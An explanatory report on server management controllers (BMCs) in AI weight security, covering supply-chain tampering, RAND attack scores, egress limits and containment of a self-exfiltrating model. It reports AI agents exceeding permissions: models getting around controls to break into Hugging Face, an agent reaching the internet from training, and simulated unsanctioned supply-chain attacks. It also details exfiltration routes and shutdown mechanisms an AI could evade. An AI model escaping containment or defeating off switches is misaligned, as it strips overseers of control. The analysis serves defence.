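Laboratories' security commitments tend to describe the attackers they aim to stop and keep server details private. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for example, it said that they weren't meant to stop sophisticated state attackers at that stage. It also said that it used more than 100 security controls to protect model weights, but an outsider can't tell from that number whether IPMI is off or who has the BMC passwords. Publishing such details could help attackers, so silence about BMCs isn't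 evidence of neglect. An independent auditor could check the settings without making them public.

### Tampering before delivery

Hardening a BMC doesn't help much if someone has altered the server before it arrives. The best-known allegation is from October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro motherboards during manufacture. According to the magazine, the chips were connected to the BMC, and the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Amazon and Apple.

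Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied the report. The US Department of Homeland Security and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. An investigations firm that Supermicro hired tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published another article in 2021, which Supermicro also disputed. No public examination of a board has confirmed the story.

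Such an implant is technically possible. In December 2018, the researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated that a small device on the link between a BMC and its flash chip could change the firmware as the BMC read it. His demonstration is not evidence that anyone had put such a device in Supermicro's products. The documented BMC implants, such as iLOBleed, are firmware, which an attacker can install without access to a factory.

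For hardware in general, Thiergart and colleagues follow NIST's supply-chain guidance, SP 800-161. Their draft calls for checking where components came from, testing for counterfeits, and physically inspecting components, with methods such as X-rays, before use and periodically afterwards. It also calls for using more than one supplier where the market allows, though that is difficult for accelerators. NVIDIA adds that buyers should ask how a vendor builds and tests its BMC firmware, and insist on the standard memory protections that were missing from the AMI firmware it studied.

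An X-ray can reveal an extra chip but not altered firmware. To detect altered firmware, the buyer would also have to use an external reader on the flash chips in a sample of new servers and compare the contents with the vendor's published images.

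## How much do these interfaces matter for the theft of model weights?

For most attackers, tricking an employee or exploiting unpatched software is an easier way to start stealing model weights than attacking a BMC. States have the skill and patience for harder methods, so the management layer matters more to a laboratory that has to defend against states. Even a thief who controls a BMC still has to find readable weights, or the key to decrypt them, and get a very large file out.

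### How RAND rates the ways in

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from guessing a password to seizing the building with soldiers. With help from experts, RAND estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method and scored the chance from 1 to 5. Each score covers 20 percentage points, from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%).

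None of RAND's 38 attack vectors is specifically about BMCs, but two come close. "Services and equipment" includes flaws in firmware and remote management. RAND's examples include a flaw in Intel's AMT, a feature for controlling computers remotely, and firmware flaws in millions of servers that came to light through a breach at the hardware maker Gigabyte. "Alternative access schemes" covers ways in that get less attention than the main login, such as consoles meant only for technical staff, and a BMC's login page fits that description well.

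| Method | Amateurs (OC1) | Lone professionals (OC2) | Crime groups and insiders (OC3) | Standard state operations (OC4) | Top state operations (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking people) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Software flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Newly found software flaws | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Services and equipment** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
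| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Password guessing | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Direct physical access | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Alternative access schemes** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Secret material, such as signing keys | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Breaking physical hardware protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Amateurs and lone professionals are most likely to succeed through trickery, exposed passwords and unpatched software. For crime groups, services and equipment score as high as bribery and newly found flaws. For the top state operations, most of the methods in the table score 4 or 5, so their scores differ little.

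The score for services and equipment covers far more than firmware. RAND includes chat software, printers and electrical wiring, and cites the thieves who got into the retailer Target through its heating and cooling system. It also cites alleged Chinese tampering with the servers of top American companies, which seems to be the disputed Supermicro story. The score of 4 for crime groups therefore doesn't mean the experts thought such groups could usually compromise a BMC's firmware.

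An attack on a BMC can also belong in other rows of RAND's table. A BMC with old firmware is unpatched software, and exploiting the IPMI password flaw is a form of password guessing. These rows have quite different scores, so the table can't provide a single rating for the management layer.

RAND's scores also assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 security, and they count an attack as successful if it helps the thief, even if it doesn't deliver the weights. A frontier laboratory should be a harder target. The experts disagreed widely about supply-chain, physical and human methods, so some of the scores that matter most here are among the least certain.

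Some of the scores are probably out of date. RAND did not include newly found software flaws among the methods it marked as likely to change very rapidly. A year later, Thiergart mentioned that somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. Moore's team relied heavily on language models for its 2026 work on BMCs. If finding such flaws now takes less skill, the scores of 1 and 2 for weaker attackers may be too low.

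RAND has since extended the framework to the techniques that AI companies use to build better models, rather than to weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 attack vectors, with help from 20 experts. The experts considered tampering with hardware supply chains much harder for amateurs and lone professionals than attacking software supply chains. They rated exposed credentials and configuration mistakes as feasible for every class of attacker.

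The experts' greatest concern was human intelligence, which includes bribery, planted employees and careless conversations. That result applies only partly to weights, because a researcher can explain a new technique in conversation but can't recite a trillion numbers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also no longer list alternative access schemes separately, so the category that best fits a BMC's login has no newer score.

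### What a thief needs besides the controller

A thief who controls a BMC still needs a way to read the weights through it. No published attack reads accelerator memory, but on an ordinary server the thief may be able to steal the weights by taking over the host while it loads them. Confidential computing is the main defence, as long as the owner checks the attestation reports and nobody taps the server's memory.

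A thief could steal a decryption key instead of readable weights. RAND makes this point about side channels, which leak information through things like power use or sound. Many experts thought side channels were too slow to leak a whole model, but a key is far smaller. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted weights. The usual defence is to keep the key outside the server until the server passes attestation.

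Systems that hold keys can have BMCs too. Fortanix's *Securing FX2200 OOB Management Ports* warns that network access to the security appliance's management port is equivalent to physical access to its console. The port's services lack strong cryptography and extensive access control, so Fortanix advises connecting the port only when it is needed. Console access doesn't allow physical tampering and doesn't necessarily expose the keys, but an operator who isolates the BMCs of its AI servers should also isolate the BMC of its key store.

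The thief also needs a path to send the weights out. Isolating the management network removes one possible path, and an egress limit makes the permitted paths too slow to be useful.

### How an egress limit works

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected zone in a given time. Because model weights are large, the limit slows their theft even if nobody detects it.

A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. If the operator caps outgoing traffic at about 254 kbit/s, a thief would need a year to send out one copy, even using the whole allowance and leaving nothing for legitimate traffic.

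A cap on outbound traffic works only if it covers every link that leads outside. If the operator caps the main network connection but overlooks a 1 Gbit/s management port, that port could carry the whole model out in about 2.2 hours at full speed.

| Link | Speed | Copy at one byte per parameter | Copy at four bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped connection | 254 kbit/s | 1 year | 6 months |
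| Sensor bus | 400 kbit/s | 231 days | 116 days |
| Management port | 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |

These times are the minimum that each link allows. To achieve them, the thief would also have to read the weights as fast as the link can send them. The published rate for reading host memory through a BMC is about 1 MB per second, far below what the port can carry.

A sensor bus normally ends inside the server, so an attacker using it would need another link to get data out. For slow buses, operators should worry more about who can send commands than about how much data could leak.

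The table includes the last column because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. RAND advises operators to assume four bits per parameter when setting a limit, since models still perform decently at that precision. Many models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which process any given word, and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might be dangerous. It recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. For the trillion-parameter model, this would reduce the one-year cap from 254 to about 25 kbit/s.

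RAND suggests limits for three of its security levels:

| Level | Suggested limit | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 400 KB per hour, for people who run their own code on the weights | About 285 years |
| SL4 | 5% of the weights' size per year, across all network connections | 20 years |
| SL5 | 50 GB per month, by any means, from a completely isolated network | 20 months |

The SL5 limit is the loosest of the three for a model of this size, partly because it is fixed while the SL4 limit grows with the model. The two limits would be equal for weights of 12 TB. At SL5, several people also have to review and approve anything that leaves the network.

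A limit on outgoing data has to cover the total as well as each user or link, because small allowances can add up. For SL3, RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB of output per month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. Together, those accounts could take out 600 GB in a year, which is more than a full four-bit copy of the example model and far above the 1% a year that RAND suggests elsewhere for the same level. A thief would need to control nearly all the accounts to take a full copy in that time.

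Experts argued heatedly about egress limits in interviews with RAND. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work. Others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

Finding every link is also difficult. Many classified government networks run automatic tests to check that they are cut off from the internet. One expert told RAND that such networks still had about 300 unintended communications a year. For SL4, RAND recommends repeatedly testing for internet access with software placed beside the weights. A test that runs only on the host could miss a connection that only the BMC can use, so an operator would need to test from both the host and the BMC.

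### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft relies heavily on egress limits. Thiergart and colleagues apply these limits to the draft's isolated Weight Enclaves, which would hold every system used to train, run, fine-tune and study the most sensitive models. Each enclave must be in a single facility and run only approved, signed software.

Hardware limits the outgoing traffic from each enclave, so an attacker who takes over the software can't raise the limit. The draft leaves the number to each laboratory, which would calculate it from the size of its models and the attackers it expects. Anything too large for the limit would have to leave on encrypted physical media, such as drives carried under guard.

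Laboratories can make better use of a small allowance by processing results before they leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending only the model's answers, without its reasoning, or combining many results into a summary. The model could also send out a general plan for an experiment and leave the details to less capable models outside.

A 254 kbit/s cap would allow roughly 5,000 English words of plain text out per second. That may be enough for a research group, but not for a chatbot with millions of users. The draft is mainly meant for laboratories close to automating their own AI research, where Thiergart and colleagues expect internal use to become more valuable than sales to customers. They also acknowledge that the approach works only if the weights are much larger than the necessary output. If powerful models became small, laboratories would need other controls.

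Enclaves could make it much harder to train one model across several sites, because companies that do this have to move large amounts of data between the sites, and enclaves can't have direct network connections to each other. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some training could work with a daily exchange of updates on physical media, but they list this as an open question.

The limit applies to all outgoing flows, so it should include traffic from BMCs. Remote screens could easily use up a 254 kbit/s allowance. An operator would probably do better to put the administrators' workstations inside the enclave and send only short logs out through the capped link. Administrators would then have to work on site, or at least within the protected area.

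### The case for treating this layer as urgent

RAND points out that states build attack tools once and reuse them, so another operation can be much cheaper than the original research. BMC firmware suits this reuse because many server makers use the same code from AMI or OpenBMC. A flaw in that code could be useful against several laboratories and their cloud providers.

The management layer can also undermine defences that seem independent. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Three security programs on the same host aren't independent if someone who controls the BMC can take over the host and switch off all three.

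A laboratory's count of trusted people may similarly leave out BMC administrators. For SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. A technician with a BMC password may not be counted among them but might be able to take over a server that holds the weights. The laboratory would have to count such technicians or limit what their accounts can do.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that states don't attack this layer. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

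### The case for fixing other things first

A thief has no reason to choose a hard route to the weights when an easier one is available. Someone who already has legitimate access to them, or root on a host that is loading them, doesn't need the BMC. Thiergart gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. The engineer took documents rather than weights, but did so without a firmware flaw, at a company that many people consider a leader in security.

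Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most frontier laboratories were only between SL2 and SL3, so they may still have had excessive access rights and unpatched software. RAND generally recommends getting the controls at one level working well before spending heavily on the next. SemiAnalysis's tests of rented clusters also support this order, since the testers got further through Kubernetes than through the management layer.

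Attacking a BMC may also leave the thief with more work than stealing an employee's credentials. If the employee can export the weights, a thief with those credentials can too. A thief who has compromised the BMC still has to get into the host and then find the weights.

### Where the two views meet

RAND's method gives a partial answer. RAND assigns the defence against an attack vector to the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. By that rule, a laboratory should start checking its equipment suppliers at SL2 and close neglected logins at SL3. At SL3, RAND also calls for critical updates to production systems, explicitly including firmware, within seven days. The management layer therefore belongs in SL3, the level most frontier laboratories were approaching in 2025, and shouldn't be left until SL5.

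Turning off IPMI, replacing factory passwords and isolating the management network are mostly configuration work, so a laboratory can do them while it fixes more common problems. The disagreement is over expensive measures, such as redesigned BMCs or inspections of flash chips. These are hard to justify for a laboratory whose employees can still download the weights. But some take years to prepare, and RAND advises laboratories that need a high level of security soon to start on slow measures early.

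Testers could provide better evidence by starting with control of a BMC in a frontier laboratory's own cluster and trying to reach weights or keys. This would extend a test RAND already recommends, which is to try to extract data from the servers that store the weights. Accelerator makers could also state whether any management controller can read accelerator memory, and let outsiders check. If testers repeatedly failed, most security spending should go to defending against easier routes to the weights. If they often succeeded, good passwords and careful employees would not be enough to protect the weights.

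Too few leaks are publicly known to settle the question. In 2024, RAND counted one leak of a leading model and arguably a second, citing news reports about language models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither leak depended on a BMC. Meta had shared its model with outside researchers before someone posted it online, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both cases fit the view that weights leak by the easiest route, but neither was a state's attack on a well-guarded model, and RAND's count ends in 2024.

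## Do they matter for containing a model that tries to copy itself out?

Unlike a thief, a model doesn't have to break into the cluster, because it already runs there. If the operator gives the model unrestricted access to a server, the model may also be able to send commands to that server's BMC. Models have found flaws in BMC firmware while working for human researchers, and have broken out of test environments by other means. None of the accounts below describes a model escaping through a BMC, a component's firmware or a sideband bus.

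The management layer also matters for a different reason. An operator may need it to switch off a server whose software no longer responds.

### A model as an insider

Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to escape as an insider, but their SL5 draft has no measures specific to such a model yet. Some of the draft's measures against human insiders, such as interviews with former colleagues and restrictions after someone leaves the company, wouldn't work on a model. The ones that do apply are limits on permissions, close monitoring, and a rule that two people must approve critical operations.

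A model can work faster than a person, and an operator may run many copies of it at once. But it can't open a server, so it would need a human accomplice to alter a memory module or tap a wire. Attacks that work entirely through software therefore matter more for containment than for theft by a state.

A model that copied its weights out would also need somewhere to run them. A state can supply its own accelerators, but a model would have to rent some, break into somebody else's or find a person willing to help.

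The operator's design determines how close a model's code gets to its weights. Other software passes the model's programs to a machine that runs them, and that machine doesn't have to be one of the servers that hold the weights. The SL5 draft requires this separation. It allows models to write and run research experiments only in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves, with limited privileges, and it forbids interactive coding inside the enclaves.

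### What models can do

The most direct evidence about BMCs comes from Moore's 2026 research. In one month, the team used 38 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. The models wrote only 161 million of these, and most of the rest was text they read. Half of the total went to large-scale measurement, and about 11% went to unpacking firmware, analysing it and developing exploits.

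The work produced the 123 confirmed flaws and 396 failed experiments. People designed the process and rated the severity of the flaws by hand, so the result shows that models can greatly extend what a small expert team can do, but not that a model could have done the research alone.

Moore also gave eight models the same module of HPE iLO 4 firmware and compared their reports against twelve known weaknesses:

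| Models that reported the weakness | Number of weaknesses |
|---|---|
| All eight | 6 |
| Seven | 2 |
| Five | 1 |
| Three | 1 |
| One | 2 |

One of the six weaknesses that every model reported was the IPMI password flaw, which has been public since 2013, so the models may have recognised it. The weaknesses that only one model reported are more informative, because they suggest that a vendor who checks its firmware with a single model will miss things that another model would find. Moore's comparison also has a category for models that described a security check the code didn't contain, a mistake that could falsely reassure a vendor.

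Newer models are much better at attacking systems. Moore presented this work in August 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that use real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Astra did worse on the medium challenges (30%) than on the hard ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

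In December, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports results from its hardest simulated company network. Unlike earlier test networks, this one had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the newer model's median time as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

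Several conditions helped the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, no security team was watching or responding, and the network was smaller than most companies' networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no login credentials or internet access.

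The setup error makes the test a poor measure of breaking in from outside, but a closer match for a model that starts inside a cluster. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the test.

The network represented the ordinary IT systems of a research company, so the result doesn't show how a model would do against an accelerator cluster's management layer. But there is little reason to expect BMCs to be harder targets. The institute had designed its network with expert advice and standard defences, while the AMI login code that NVIDIA studied in 2023 lacked the usual memory protections.

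### What models have done without permission

A model's abilities matter less if it stays within its permissions, but in 2026 some models didn't. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that several OpenAI models got around their controls in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that Astra, its most capable model, was not involved, so the break-in didn't require it.

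OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks, which it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and by adding new monitoring rules. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent reached the public internet from a training environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all training and testing of its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved.

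eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations' systems during tests. In September, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target by tampering with something it gets from others, such as a software package.

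These cases are good evidence that models sometimes exceed their permissions, but much weaker evidence that a model would try to copy itself out. The September agent, for instance, sent out questions rather than weights.

The absence of BMCs from these accounts is only mildly reassuring, because a model would probably try easier routes first, and laboratories are now closing those. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment, and that their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. As laboratories fix problems like these, the parts they haven't tested will become relatively more attractive.

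### When a model has root

Many BMCs are designed to treat commands from the host's root account as an administrator's. On such a server, an operator who gives a model root on the host also gives it administrator access to the BMC, so the model doesn't need to find a flaw in the firmware.

A model with root inside a virtual machine normally can't use the host's channel to its BMC. The SL5 draft allows models' experiments to run in either a virtual machine or a separate physical one. A model with root on a physical machine would be in much the same position as a customer who rents a bare-metal server. Cloud providers close the channel to the BMC on those servers, and a laboratory could do the same on the machines it gives its models.

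Closing the channel is also worthwhile on hosts that run virtual machines. If it stays open, the virtual machine is the only barrier between the model and the BMC, and OpenAI's tests suggest that a capable model may escape it.

How much a model could do with one BMC depends on where the server is and what else its BMC can reach. A server that only runs experiments may never hold the model's weights. But if its BMC shares a management network with the BMCs of servers that do, that network connects two areas the operator meant to keep apart. The SL5 draft doesn't address this case directly. A laboratory that follows the draft could keep its experiments outside the Weight Enclaves and still connect the experiment servers to the enclaves through their BMCs. The laboratory could prevent this by using separate management networks or by following Moore's stricter advice to isolate each BMC from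 the others.

Network monitoring won't reveal commands between a host and its own BMC, because they never cross the management network. The operator would need the BMC's event log to notice a new BMC account or a changed password.

After a model has had root access on a physical machine, the operator should also verify the firmware before using the machine for more sensitive work, as with a server that a customer returns.

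*Securing AI testing environments* (2026), Australian government guidance for organisations that test AI agents' hacking abilities, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. BMC passwords, by contrast, tend to last for years, so an operator shouldn't store them anywhere a model's code can read.

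### Remote control as a way to stop a model

The features that make a BMC dangerous also make it useful in an emergency. It can cut a server's power without help from the operating system, so it should still be able to do so if a model has taken over the host.

OpenAI's main method of stopping its models doesn't involve power. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs on its research infrastructure and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

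1. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of a job that it wants to stop.
2. When that job next asks for output from the model, the inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the inference engine refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the inference engine refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until the service is back.

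This method depends on the inference engine checking permissions and enforcing the result. It is only as trustworthy as the servers that run the engine, and their security depends partly on their BMCs. It also can't stop a copy of the model that runs on different software, elsewhere in the cluster or outside it.

| Way to stop a model | What it depends on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse its requests for output | Inference software that checks permissions | Doesn't affect a copy running on other software |
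| Cut the power through the BMC | Unaltered BMC firmware, a working management network and a valid login | Loses any work since the last checkpoint |
| Cut the power outside the server | Control of the power strip or circuit | May also stop other machines |

Control Room is designed to stop models if it breaks, but a server generally keeps running when its BMC stops working. Anyone who disabled the BMC would therefore remove the operator's remote off switch. Altered firmware might be harder to notice than a disabled BMC, because an implant like iLOBleed might be able to report that a server was off when it wasn't. An operator who relies on BMCs in emergencies would want to confirm a shutdown independently, for example by measuring the rack's power draw.

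Cutting the power outside the server bypasses the BMC, but the equipment that does this remotely also needs protection. Moore's scan found 875 power distribution units that answered on the public internet.

The September incident shows that deciding to stop a training run can take much longer than stopping it. According to Stan, an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Fortune (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI's new rules gave staff 30 minutes to show that an alert was false before they had to pause the run.

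A 1 Gbit/s management port could carry about 4 GB in 35 seconds, or 0.4% of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, and the whole model in two and a half hours. Nothing suggests that the September agent had access to its weights, but these transfer times show why a fast off switch isn't enough without quick detection, or an egress limit that allows more time for detection.

OpenAI has since tried to remove the human delay in the clearest cases. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on measures OpenAI published in November, says that training now takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

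A bill introduced in Congress in July would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, and in September California's governor told state officials to advance a similar requirement. Experts cited by Stan doubt that an off switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centres and a company may not control all of them. In a rented cluster, the provider may hold the BMC accounts, so the laboratory would have to ask the provider to cut the power. A contract could settle in advance who may give that order and how quickly the provider must act.

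Security rules can also slow an emergency stop. The SL5 draft requires two people to approve critical operations, but it includes NIST's warning that such rules are risky when safety requires an immediate response. Turning a server off exposes no weights, so a laboratory could let one person do it while requiring two for firmware changes or new accounts. Many BMCs already support this, because they let an account below administrator level control the power.

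The Australian guidance advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems. For an AI cluster, a realistic test would include a server whose operating system ignores commands and a BMC that doesn't respond.
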